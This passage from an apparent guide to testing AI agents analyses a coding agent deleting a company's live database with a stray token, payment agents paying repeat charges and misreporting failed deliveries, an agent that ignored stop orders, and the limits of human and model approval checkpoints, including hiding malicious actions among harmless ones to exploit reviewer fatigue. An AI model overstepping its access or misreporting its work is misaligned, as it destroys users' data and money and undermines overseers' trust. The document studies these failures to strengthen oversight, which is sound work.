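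For the migration, the simplest protection is to keep the text column for a few weeks after adding the numeric one. The groups can use the new column straight away, and if they find a mistake, they can convert the original entries again without touching the results they have added since.

### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, the coding tool Cursor, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Jer Crane, the company's founder, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes. It ran into a problem with its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, a code that authorizes requests to the hosting company, Railway. It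 found one in an unrelated file and sent a single deletion request. The volume held the live data, and deleting it also deleted the backups.

Crane published this account about 30 hours later, when PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup and the recent data seemed lost. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site and later recovered all the data, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab. The deletion request had made the backups look unavailable to the customer.

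Crane also complained that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered tokens limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but conceded that its website didn't make the choice obvious and that the token used in the deletion covered the whole account. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But PocketOS had created the token to manage its web addresses, and none of the limits Abdelwahab lists restricts which actions such a token can take. A token for managing the live service's addresses might therefore still have been able to delete the service's data.

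When asked to explain itself, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. An agent's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour. But if it did guess, it guessed wrong, whereas the agents in the flight-booking task correctly suspected that they were in a test. Mistaking a real system for a test is the more dangerous error, since the agent may delete a company's records rather than just take a little unnecessary care.

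A preview might not have helped, because the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers. A person approving it would have had to know or look up that the string referred to live data. A useful preview would have named the database and shown that customers were using it. The agent also sent its request directly to Railway rather than through its dashboard, so a preview in the dashboard would not have appeared.

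A rehearsal on a copy would not have been enough either, because the agent was already working in a copy and the token could still reach the live system. Staging protects the live system only if nothing in staging can reach it. Testers can check this by searching the agent's environment for every password and token, then trying each one on a harmless live resource to see what it can reach.

A test with simulated tools could have revealed the behaviour, but only if someone had thought to combine a login problem with a powerful token in an unrelated file. Crane reports that Railway's chief executive responded to the news with "We have evals for this." Those evals evidently didn't prevent the agent from using the token.

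A delay was the measure most likely to have worked. When a person deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it, and the person could cancel during that time. Deletion requests from programs took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to those requests and to the backups. Because Railway applies the delay itself, it works whichever tool the agent uses and whether or not the agent follows its instructions. Cordon would have helped only if the agent's commands had passed through it, and the rule against destructive actions in Cursor's instructions depended on the agent obeying it.

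A delay only works if someone notices the deletion in time. The deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, and Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. But if the volume had held an archive that people rarely opened, the 48 hours would have run out on Sunday, before anyone was back at work.

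## Testing payment agents with real money

Railway's 48-hour delay gives a customer time to cancel a mistaken deletion, but some payments are final in less than a second. Money is still easier to test with than a database or a robot arm, because a tester can make the stakes as small as they like, for example by having the agent make a real purchase for a tenth of a cent.

The tester gives the agent a task that requires purchases and a wallet or card with a fixed limit, which caps the total loss. Afterwards the tester scores both the agent's report and the ledger, the payment system's own record of who received how much and when. Both scores are needed because an agent can value a company correctly after paying twice for the same filing, and two agents with identical ledgers can produce very different results. In one test, two agents each spent three cents on three web searches for the same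 question, but one answer scored 100 out of 100 and the other scored zero.

### Payments that nobody can reverse

A cardholder can dispute a payment for up to 120 days, according to Reppel, Caspers and colleagues (2025), in *x402*. Their paper describes a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets agents pay for individual web requests, usually in USDC, a digital token worth one dollar. The payments settle on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, in about a fifth of a second, and nobody can reverse them. A purchase has four steps:

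1. The agent requests some data.
2. The server replies that payment is required. It states the maximum price, the payee, an expiry time and a one-time code that prevents reuse of the same authorization.
3. The agent signs an authorization for no more than that price and repeats the request.
4. The server checks the authorization, submits the payment to the blockchain and returns the data.

*x402-lifecycle-fsm* (2026), a proposal to extend the protocol, notes that the base specification covers a single exchange and has no standard procedure for later steps such as reversals. An agent that pays the wrong seller therefore depends on that seller to send the money back.

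Mistakes are more costly when payments are final, but they are also easier to score, because the record of an on-chain payment doesn't change once it settles. A card ledger can change for months, so a tester who looks only at the final balance would miss any mistaken purchase that someone had since disputed successfully. Card fees also rule out very small payments. Reppel and colleagues put a typical fee at 30 cents plus 2.9%, so the fee on a payment of a tenth of a cent would be about 300 times the payment itself.

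Disputing a charge may also protect the buyer less than it seems to. According to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), Visa's October 2026 rules make the cardholder responsible for a registered agent's actions, as if the cardholder had made the payment. Chargeflow, which sells dispute services to merchants, notes that Visa doesn't say how a bank should apply the rule in a given case. The payment processor Worldpay writes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that liability is largely unresolved in disputes that go beyond straightforward fraud. A tester who uses a card should therefore budget as if every mistaken payment were lost.

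### Spending limits and signed mandates

The simplest spending cap is a wallet that contains only what the tester can afford to lose. AP2, a protocol that Google announced in 2025, allows more specific limits through mandates, which are signed records of what an agent may buy. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who won't be present for the purchase signs an open mandate that sets conditions. When the agent finds a purchase that meets them, it signs a closed mandate for that exact purchase. The merchant and the payment companies then use ordinary code to compare the two mandates.

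AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists conditions that a mandate can include, such as permitted payees, a price range for each payment, a total budget and a list of acceptable items. For the chemical screen, a chemist could allow two suppliers, up to $60 an order and $150 in total. If the mandate also lists triethylamine by its stock number, the supplier's software will reject an order for triethanolamine. If it lists only suppliers and prices, an order for the wrong chemical passes every check. In *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments by agents, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) call this kind of problem "misuse under valid authorization".

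A limit on each payment doesn't limit the total, since 100 orders of $60 cost $6,000. A total budget does, but only if whoever checks the mandate keeps track of earlier payments. The tester can test this by having the agent split one over-budget purchase into several small ones. The tester should also log rejected payments, since they don't appear in the ledger.

Card networks offer similar controls. Visa's *Find and Buy with AI* describes spending limits and conditions that consumers set for their agents. According to Visa's documentation, developers go through two test environments, both using only test data, before they reach the live network. Visa also runs a program called Agentic Ready, in which banks test agents' payments with live cards and real merchants (Visa, 2026). The announcement gives no results, so the best published figures come from on-chain payments.

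### Dishonest sellers and tiny budgets

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 model configurations (a model plus its settings) on 80 payment tasks, for a total of 960 runs. The agents bought data in USDC through x402, with a budget for each task, which was 2.4 cents in one published example.

The agent made real payments to simulated sellers. Some quoted more than the listed price, asked the agent to pay again for data it had already bought, delivered the wrong item or imitated another seller. A program with fixed rules scored each run by comparing the charges on the blockchain with the sellers' quotes, the deliveries and the agent's expense report.

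Agents failed 175 of the 960 runs, and 119 of those failures included a money error (a payment or budget error). The table shows seven of the 12 configurations. Its last column is a measure of waste, explained below.

| Model | Payment tasks passed (of 80) | Tasks with a money error | Tasks with dishonest sellers and similar traps passed (of 26) | Estimated waste per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 0 | 25 | $21.0 |
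| GPT-6 Astra | 79 | 0 | 26 | $32.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 79 | 0 | 25 | $33.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78 | 0 | 25 | $26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58 | 12 | 7 | $58.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 | 28 | 9 | $65.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 26 | 2 | $70.8 |

When a seller asked for a second payment, agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases (48%), but few models were close to that average. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests it received, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. If a model reacts to a trap the same way every time, a tester learns little more from nine encounters than from one or two, and would learn more from nine different traps.

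The ledger also revealed errors in the agents' own reports. An incorrect expense report was the main fault in 10 of the failed runs. Another 12 failed mainly because of problems with evidence or deliveries, including failed deliveries that an agent reported as received.

One task shows how the scoring works. Opus and Sonnet had each made 12 purchases at a tenth of a cent apiece when a seller asked them to pay again for a filing sheet. Opus refused, bought the sheet from another seller for one cent and passed, having spent 2.2 cents in all. Sonnet paid the extra tenth of a cent and failed, although it spent only 1.3 cents.

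So Sonnet, the agent that failed, had spent less of its client's money. The strict rule still makes sense as a test of conduct, because a buyer who pays a repeat charge whenever that is the cheaper option gives every seller a reason to ask for payment twice. But Sonnet arguably made the better purchase, since paying twice was still far cheaper than the alternative.

### What the waste figure measures

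Chen and colleagues also gave the 12 configurations 76 research questions that required buying live data. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the models being tested, graded the answers against a scoring guide, and the researchers then reviewed every score by hand.

Their waste measure combines the two sets of tasks. The cost of a run, C, is what the agent paid sellers plus the price of running the model. The wasted share, u, is 1 for a failed payment task and 0 for a passed one. For a research answer, it is the share of available marks that the answer missed. The wasted share of all spending on one set of tasks is

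r = Σ(C × u) / ΣC

If a client spends $50 on payment tasks and $50 on research, the waste is

W = 50 × r(payments) + 50 × r(research)

For Claude Fable 5.2, the wasted shares were 2.7% and 39.2%, so W = 1.35 + 19.60, or about $21.

Very little of that $21 went to dishonest sellers. Of the $50 for research, sellers received about 15 cents, and the rest paid for running the model. Even on payment tasks, a small error can count as a large loss. If a failed run by Sonnet cost as much as its average payment task, about 44 cents, the measure counts all of it as waste, even if the only error was a duplicate charge of a tenth of a cent. The waste figure is therefore useful for comparing value for money, but a model's money errors are a better guide to whether to give it a wallet.

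### Limits of the benchmark

Each configuration attempted each task only once, so we can't tell whether a model that passed a task would pass it again. Based on the published averages, all 960 payment runs cost about $590 in total, including model usage, so five attempts at every task would have cost about $3,000.

A model with no money errors in 80 tasks could still make one in up to 3.7% of similar tasks, by the calculation used earlier for collisions. A seller can also succeed without causing a money error. Fable and Gemini each accepted one wrong delivery, which the benchmark counts separately.

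BlockRun, the company behind the benchmark, runs the gateway the agents used to reach their models, so it may gain if more people let agents spend money. It did publish its results and examples.

Chen and colleagues didn't repeat their tasks with test tokens, so the study doesn't show how much the real money mattered. Reppel and colleagues describe test wallets and mock servers that let developers try x402 without spending anything. Because the sellers in Chen and colleagues' study followed fixed patterns, a free test of this kind might have exposed the same duplicate payments. Real settlement, though, provides a record that doesn't depend on the test program, and it can expose faults in the payment system itself.

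### An office shop run by Claude

Tests with scripted sellers cover only the tricks that someone has thought of. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a more open test, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked the fridge and acted as the wholesaler.

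The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they cost and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that sold for $15 online. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up, a failure few testers would think to write a task for. Customers also talked it into discounts, and after announcing that it would end them, it brought them back within days.

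The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) used newer models and better tools, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The agent still exceeded its authority. After a report of shoplifting, it tried to hire a staff member as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

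Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive to enforce discipline. The chief executive agent approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. Anthropic attributes some of this agent's failings to both agents running on the same model and sharing blind spots, which is a reason not to rely on one copy of a model to approve another copy's spending.

A trial like this reveals kinds of failure but can't measure how often they happen. Nobody counted how many times staff tried each trick, and no situation occurred twice under the same conditions. It is also uncertain why the shop did better. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions along the way, and part of the improvement may have come from staff beginning to tire of pressing for discounts. The second phase also didn't test unsupervised buying, because the agent couldn't pay and had to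 ask a person to make each purchase.

### Four markets, one of them real

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows how to get a proper comparison from an open-ended trial. Agents interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then traded on their behalf without asking anyone to approve a deal. The same 69 people had agents in four parallel markets. Anthropic honoured the deals from only one, and didn't tell participants which until they had rated their results from all four.

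In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Each participant had a $100 budget, which Anthropic paid out afterwards, adjusted for what the person had bought and sold. Because participants traded only with one another, these adjustments cancelled out, and Anthropic paid $6,900 in budgets regardless of how badly the agents traded. The other three markets provided more data without any exchange of goods.

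In two of the markets, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Participants didn't notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. A tester who only asked users whether they were satisfied would have missed a difference of about a fifth of the median price.

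One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. The ledger would show a payment within budget at an agreed price, so only the owner could tell that the purchase was a mistake. However, the participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic notes that it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial.

### From cents to thousands

None of these experiments gave the same agents both small and large budgets, so they provide only indirect evidence that agents that are careful with cents will be careful with larger sums.

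The best argument for the prediction is that an agent refuses a repeat charge by checking its receipts, which works equally well for a tenth of a cent and for $1,000. Opus and Sonnet also behaved consistently, which suggests that each has a settled habit.

But with sums this small, checking a charge can cost more than it saves. Opus cost an average of 76 cents per payment task, so a few extra sentences of reasoning could easily cost more than a charge of a tenth of a cent. An agent that adjusts its care to the stakes might look careless in the benchmark but behave well with a large order. A tester could check this by multiplying every price and budget by 1,000, so that 2.4 cents becomes $24. The tester would get nearly all the money back if payments to the simulated sellers went into a wallet the tester controls.

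Raising the prices in a test wouldn't make its sellers more inventive, whereas real people will design a new fraud to steal $10,000 that they wouldn't design for a tenth of a cent. In Project Vend, staff kept finding new tricks for months. When their attempts slowed, Anthropic let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try, and they found more ways to get free goods. An agent's record against familiar traps is weak evidence of how it would handle a seller who studies it, or one who trades honestly until the agent's spending limit goes up.

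An agent can also commit its client to a later loss without paying anything at the time. Both agents in Project Vend's second phase were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions at 65 cents a pound. If the market price was higher in January, the shop would pay the customer the difference, which would be $540 at $2 a pound. A spending cap would not have blocked the contract, because signing it involved no payment. A member of staff stopped it because they knew that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. Limits on an agent's authority should therefore cover the commitments it can make as well as its payments.

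### Raising limits on the strength of a record

Chen and colleagues recommend giving each model spending authority according to its measured performance, and checking receipts and prices before payment. The large differences between models support this. Opus and Sonnet come from the same developer but behaved in opposite ways, so a client who relied on the brand could easily choose badly.

The record can also help set the size of the limit. If an agent makes errors in at most a share p of its purchases, and an error loses at most the full price L, the average loss per purchase is no more than

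p × L

If an agent completes 80 tasks without a money error, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is 3.7%. At that rate, a client willing to lose an average of $1 per purchase could set a limit of about $27 per purchase, assuming an error loses the full amount. A limit of $1,000 would require a bound of 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 tasks without a money error.

This calculation assumes that future purchases will resemble the tested ones. A higher spending limit makes that less likely because it attracts more capable fraudsters. Changing the model or its instructions can also make the old record irrelevant. A poor record is therefore a better reason to refuse an agent authority than a good record is to grant it, especially when the client can choose another model that declined every repeat charge.

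Simple software could make some of this trust unnecessary. Sellers' traps worked 141 times in the benchmark, and 112 of those were repeat charges or charges above the listed price. A program that compares each request with earlier receipts and the listed price could block both, whichever model the client uses. The other 29 cases, such as wrong deliveries, require judging what the seller supplied. Because of these cases, the client has more reason to raise the limit on purchases that the seller will refund than on transfers that are final once they settle.

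## How much human approval catches

In Project Vend, a staff member stopped the onion contract because they happened to know about a 1958 law. Many operators rely on people in the same way, by making the agent wait for approval before it does anything serious. But in two recent experiments, people approved between 24% and 67% of the requests they should have refused, depending on the design of the checkpoint.

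### Four kinds of checkpoint

A chemist could supervise the agent in the chemical screen by approving every order, script edit and movement of the arm before it happens. But a plate with 28 wells needs at least 28 injections, and the approval requests would look almost identical.

Approving a plan takes less time than approving each step, because the chemist reads the list of steps once and the agent then carries them out. But the agent makes many choices after the chemist has approved the plan, such as which pack size to order when the usual one is out of stock.

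The chemist could instead review only risky actions. A program or a second AI model sorts the agent's actions and sends the chemist those that look dangerous, much as the filter at Duke required an operator's token for sensitive instruments. This reduces the number of requests, but the chemist never sees a harmful action that the sorting misses.

Finally, the chemist could watch the agent work and interrupt it if necessary, as safety drivers do in driverless cars. This works only if the chemist notices a problem in time and the agent stops when told. A person can't react fast enough to stop a payment that settles in a fifth of a second. Even when there is time to step in, the agent may not obey. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts a case in which a safety researcher had told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began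 deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and carried on when told to stop.

### Measuring the reviewer

With any of these checkpoints, an evaluator has to test the person and the agent together. The reviewer's detection rate is the share of harmful actions they refuse, and their false-refusal rate is the share of harmless actions they refuse. Both matter, because a reviewer who refuses everything catches every harmful action but makes the agent useless. The reviewer also has limited attention, so both rates can change over a day.

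Operators often know only how many requests people approve, and they can infer little from that about how many harmful actions people catch. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, a coding agent, accept 93% of its permission prompts. If ten of every 1,000 prompts were for harmful actions, the 70 prompts that users refused could include all ten or none of them.

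Anthropic warns that frequent prompts cause approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93% figure is consistent with fatigue, but careful reviewers of a good agent would also approve nearly everything. Distinguishing fatigue from careful review requires knowing which requests were harmful.

### Supervision in everyday use

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending a customer an email, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. The 73% figure is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

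In this sample, 0.8% is about 8,000 calls. The averages don't show whether people were involved in those calls or mostly in harmless ones. People were involved in 67% of calls in highly complex tasks, compared with 87% in the simplest.

Records from Claude Code show how supervision changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share rises to more than 40%. They also interrupt more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns, up from 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

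The interruptions are weak evidence that people catch harmful actions. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Anthropic argues from these patterns that policymakers shouldn't require people to approve every action, and should focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively. That is reasonable for code edits, which people can test and undo. It is less convincing for the 0.8% of actions that are irreversible, where intervening afterwards is too late. Anthropic also sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in rules that require fewer approvals.

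### Approving actions that nobody asked for

In August 2026, Yan had 113 US adults from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. The user's task required 11 of the agent's 18 actions. The other seven were overreaches, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

One group of 34 people approved or rejected each action separately. They approved 94% of the required actions and 40% of the overreaching ones (96 of 238). Among the overreaching actions, 88% of the group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, while 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. Excluding the airport call, the group approved 32% of overreaching actions.

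Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. A person may want $12 of travel insurance they didn't ask for, and nobody lost real money in the simulation. But about a third of the group also let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, which is harder to explain as something they wanted.

A second group of 35 people set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. This group blocked 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% for the first group. After adjustment, the gap was 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32).

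People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw. Only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead did so under an "allow" rule.

It isn't clear why this group was more lenient, but perhaps people relaxed because they had already taken a precaution. The comparison is also imperfect because Yan assigned the last recruits only to this group, and its members saw only the actions that their own rules sent back to them.

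For the remaining 44 people, an AI model first screened the 18 actions and sent ten for human review, including all seven that overreached. People still approved those seven 46% of the time. All three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, so an operator can't find a weak checkpoint by asking users whether they feel in control.

### What the prompt shows

Some harmful requests look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so an ordinary approval prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

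One study tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
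| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

The last kind of prompt combined the relevant steps in one statement, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Detection was 31 points higher with this kind of prompt than with the first, while false refusals were only six points higher. People were therefore better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, not just more suspicious.

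Most of the improvement came from showing more information. Stating the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by a further eight points after adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a 20-point reduction to a four-point increase. Stating the consequence also didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with each of the last two prompts.

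Real reviewers probably do worse than this. The sessions lasted only about 20 minutes, and half the requests were harmful, which gave reviewers a reason to read carefully. In ordinary use, harmful requests are much rarer, so most refusals will be false alarms. If ten requests in 1,000 are harmful, a reviewer with the best rates in the table would catch about eight of them and wrongly refuse about 140 others.

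### Reviewing long runs

When an agent takes dozens of steps, people often review the work at the end or at intervals. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of such reviews, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an interface that lets people supervise a web-browsing agent by editing its plan, taking over the browser and approving irreversible actions.

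In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

The second study compared ways of summarizing a finished run. Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. Each type of summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

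For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full record of the run. People who spotted an error took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the ordinary display. But overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, and people who missed an error were more confident in their answer (4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6). The researchers had written the checklists by hand and ticked a requirement whenever the agent claimed to have met it, even if it hadn't. The false ticks may have reassured people, and an automatic checklist could easily have the same fault.

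These participants judged finished answers that had not yet caused any harm, and they had a loose five-minute limit to check facts in the browser. Someone approving an injection has less time and can't try the action first.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied when users should review an agent's work. Their simulated shopping agent got each step right 87.5% of the time, so the chance of at least one error was 23% after two steps and 66% after eight. Frequent checks take time, but they make errors easier to find and leave less work to redo. Zhou and colleagues' method chooses the checkpoints that minimize expected total time.

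The study compared its schedule of intermediate checks with a single check at the end. The 48 participants finished tasks 13.5% faster with the intermediate checks, and 81% preferred them. The checks saved about 29% of the time when the agent made its mistake early and 2% when the mistake came midway, but they made the task 4.5% slower when it came late.

The method accounts only for time and assumes that people can fix any mistake by going back. In the chemical screen, the fastest schedule might put a check just after the injections, when the sample is already gone. Zhou and colleagues suggest exploring mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. Their method also assumes that reviewers notice any error when they check, but participants in their preliminary study missed an existing error in five of 40 trials.

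### Ten prompts or three hundred

If an agent attempts H harmful actions, the checkpoint shows a share s of them to a person, and the person refuses a share d of those, the number caught is

H × s × d

Suppose an agent attempts four harmful actions a day. One operator shows the reviewer ten approval prompts a day, including three for harmful actions, and the reviewer catches 90% of the harmful actions they see. Another operator requires approval for every action, so the reviewer sees all four harmful actions among 300 prompts but catches 30% of them.

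| | Ten prompts | 300 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions shown | 3 | 4 |
| Assumed detection rate | 90% | 30% |
| Harmful actions caught | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Harmful actions that get through | 1.3 | 2.8 |

The first operator never sees one of the harmful actions but still catches more than twice as many as the second. These rates are assumed, not measured. Asking for approval of every action would be safer if the operator could catch more than 67.5% of the harmful ones. But at 33 seconds per decision, 300 prompts take two and three-quarter hours, compared with less than six minutes for ten.

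The idea comes from Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, which models a tiring reviewer and does not study real people. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes on the first C requests. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests reviewed so far. With C = 25, reliability reaches its minimum at the 65th request and averages 32% over 300 requests, close to the 30% assumed in the example.

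Turan applied this curve to 125 coding actions, most of them deliberately difficult. With C = 25, the safest policy was to ask about 64% of the actions, which let through 42% of the dangerous ones. Asking about every action let through 57%. An attacker could exploit the same fatigue by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. Adding 50 harmless actions gave the attacker a 40% chance of success against a policy that asked about 88% of routine actions, but no chance against one that asked about 26%.

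As Turan acknowledges, these results follow from the assumed fatigue curve. They show that extra prompts could make an agent less safe, but not how quickly real reviewers tire. The experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues can't show this either, because no participant made more than 18 scored decisions.

### Letting a model choose the prompts

Showing people fewer approval prompts helps only if they still see the important ones. In Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code, a second AI model handles most approvals. The company's incident log includes cases where agents deleted shared code branches after misreading an instruction and tried to run migrations on a live database.

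The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to win approval. A fast first stage tends to block uncertain actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one blocks. If the model refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and calls in a person.

This system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Because the second sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from cases where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any harm that nobody noticed.

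In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, but that request didn't authorize it to overwrite the shared history.

The 17% miss rate is lower than people's miss rates in the experiments, but the tests used different actions, so they don't show which reviewer is better. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

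Cursor, the coding tool involved in the PocketOS deletion, has a similar system. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that the system blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. It explains each block to the agent, which can often find a safer way to continue, so only about 7% of chats are interrupted. These vendor-reported figures show that the system saves people's attention, but they don't include a miss rate, so we can't tell how much harm it lets through.

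Using a model and a person together still leaves the weaknesses of both. If the model refers 83% of harmful actions to a person, who refuses 76% of those, together they stop about 63%. This estimate assumes the person does equally well on every action, but the model may refer the obvious ones and miss those that a person would also find difficult.

### Damage that approval didn't prevent

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't include enough information about what the command would do. Some reports had both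 problems.

A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the file contains. A reviewer who sees only the command can't detect harmful code in the file, however carefully they read the prompt.

Public reports can't show how often approval fails, because people rarely report harmful actions they refused. The reports do show that an approval prompt offers no protection once users have switched it off, so a test with attentive reviewers will overestimate the protection in practice. An operator should also record how often people use automatic approval.

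Zhong and colleagues propose holding back changes to files until the user has seen their actual effects, as Cordon does. Their system still asks before the agent reads sensitive files, because reading a password can't be undone. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the system held the changes for the user to review, so preventing that damage would still depend on how often users notice it.

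Approval can also fail because someone has given an agent too much access. The Financial Times blamed AI for a December 2025 interruption at Amazon's cloud business that involved the company's coding agent, Kiro. The newspaper also reported a second event. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, a misconfigured role, and not AI. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it and denied that a second event had affected its cloud business.

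Amazon argues that the same misconfiguration could cause trouble with any developer tool, or with no tool at all. That is a good reason to fix the permissions, but it doesn't show whether the agent chose its actions well. Both explanations can be partly right, since an agent can make a bad choice that only excessive access allows it to carry out. For an evaluator, the person who sets the permissions is part of the system, so a permissions error counts as a failure whichever explanation is correct.

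Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Reviewers approve access rather than every command, so they make fewer decisions. But a reviewer who approves the wrong role may let through every harmful action that the role permits.

### Testing a checkpoint with planted errors

An operator can also plant errors, as in testing a digital twin, to measure what fraction of them a reviewer catches. In the chemical screen, these could include an order for triethanolamine instead of triethylamine, an injection of 20 microlitres instead of 2, and an arm movement past an open drawer.

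The tester should insert each error where the agent would issue the command, not directly into the reviewer's queue. The test then covers both the reviewer and the step that decides which commands need approval. If that step lets a command through without review, the reviewer has no chance to catch the error. If the reviewer approves the command, the system should log the approval and discard the command so that a missed error doesn't cause damage.

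Each planted error also needs a harmless counterpart that differs only in the detail that makes the error harmful. Otherwise the reviewer may learn to recognize planted requests by their style. Evaluators can also use the counterparts to measure the reviewer's false-refusal rate on requests of similar difficulty. Hossain and colleagues used 36 such pairs of harmful and harmless tasks to test the software behind their prompts.

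Suppose a reviewer catches 45 of 60 planted errors, or 75% (95% confidence interval: 63% to 84%). At one planted error per working day, the test takes 12 weeks. Ten a day would take just over a week, but the reviewer would come to expect errors and read more carefully than usual. The tester should tell reviewers that planted errors will sometimes appear, but not when.

Spreading the errors over quiet and busy days and the start and end of shifts would show how much attention declines. An operator could then replace Turan's assumed curve with a measured one before deciding how many prompts to show. Several reviewers should take part, because 60 decisions by one person reveal little about their colleagues.

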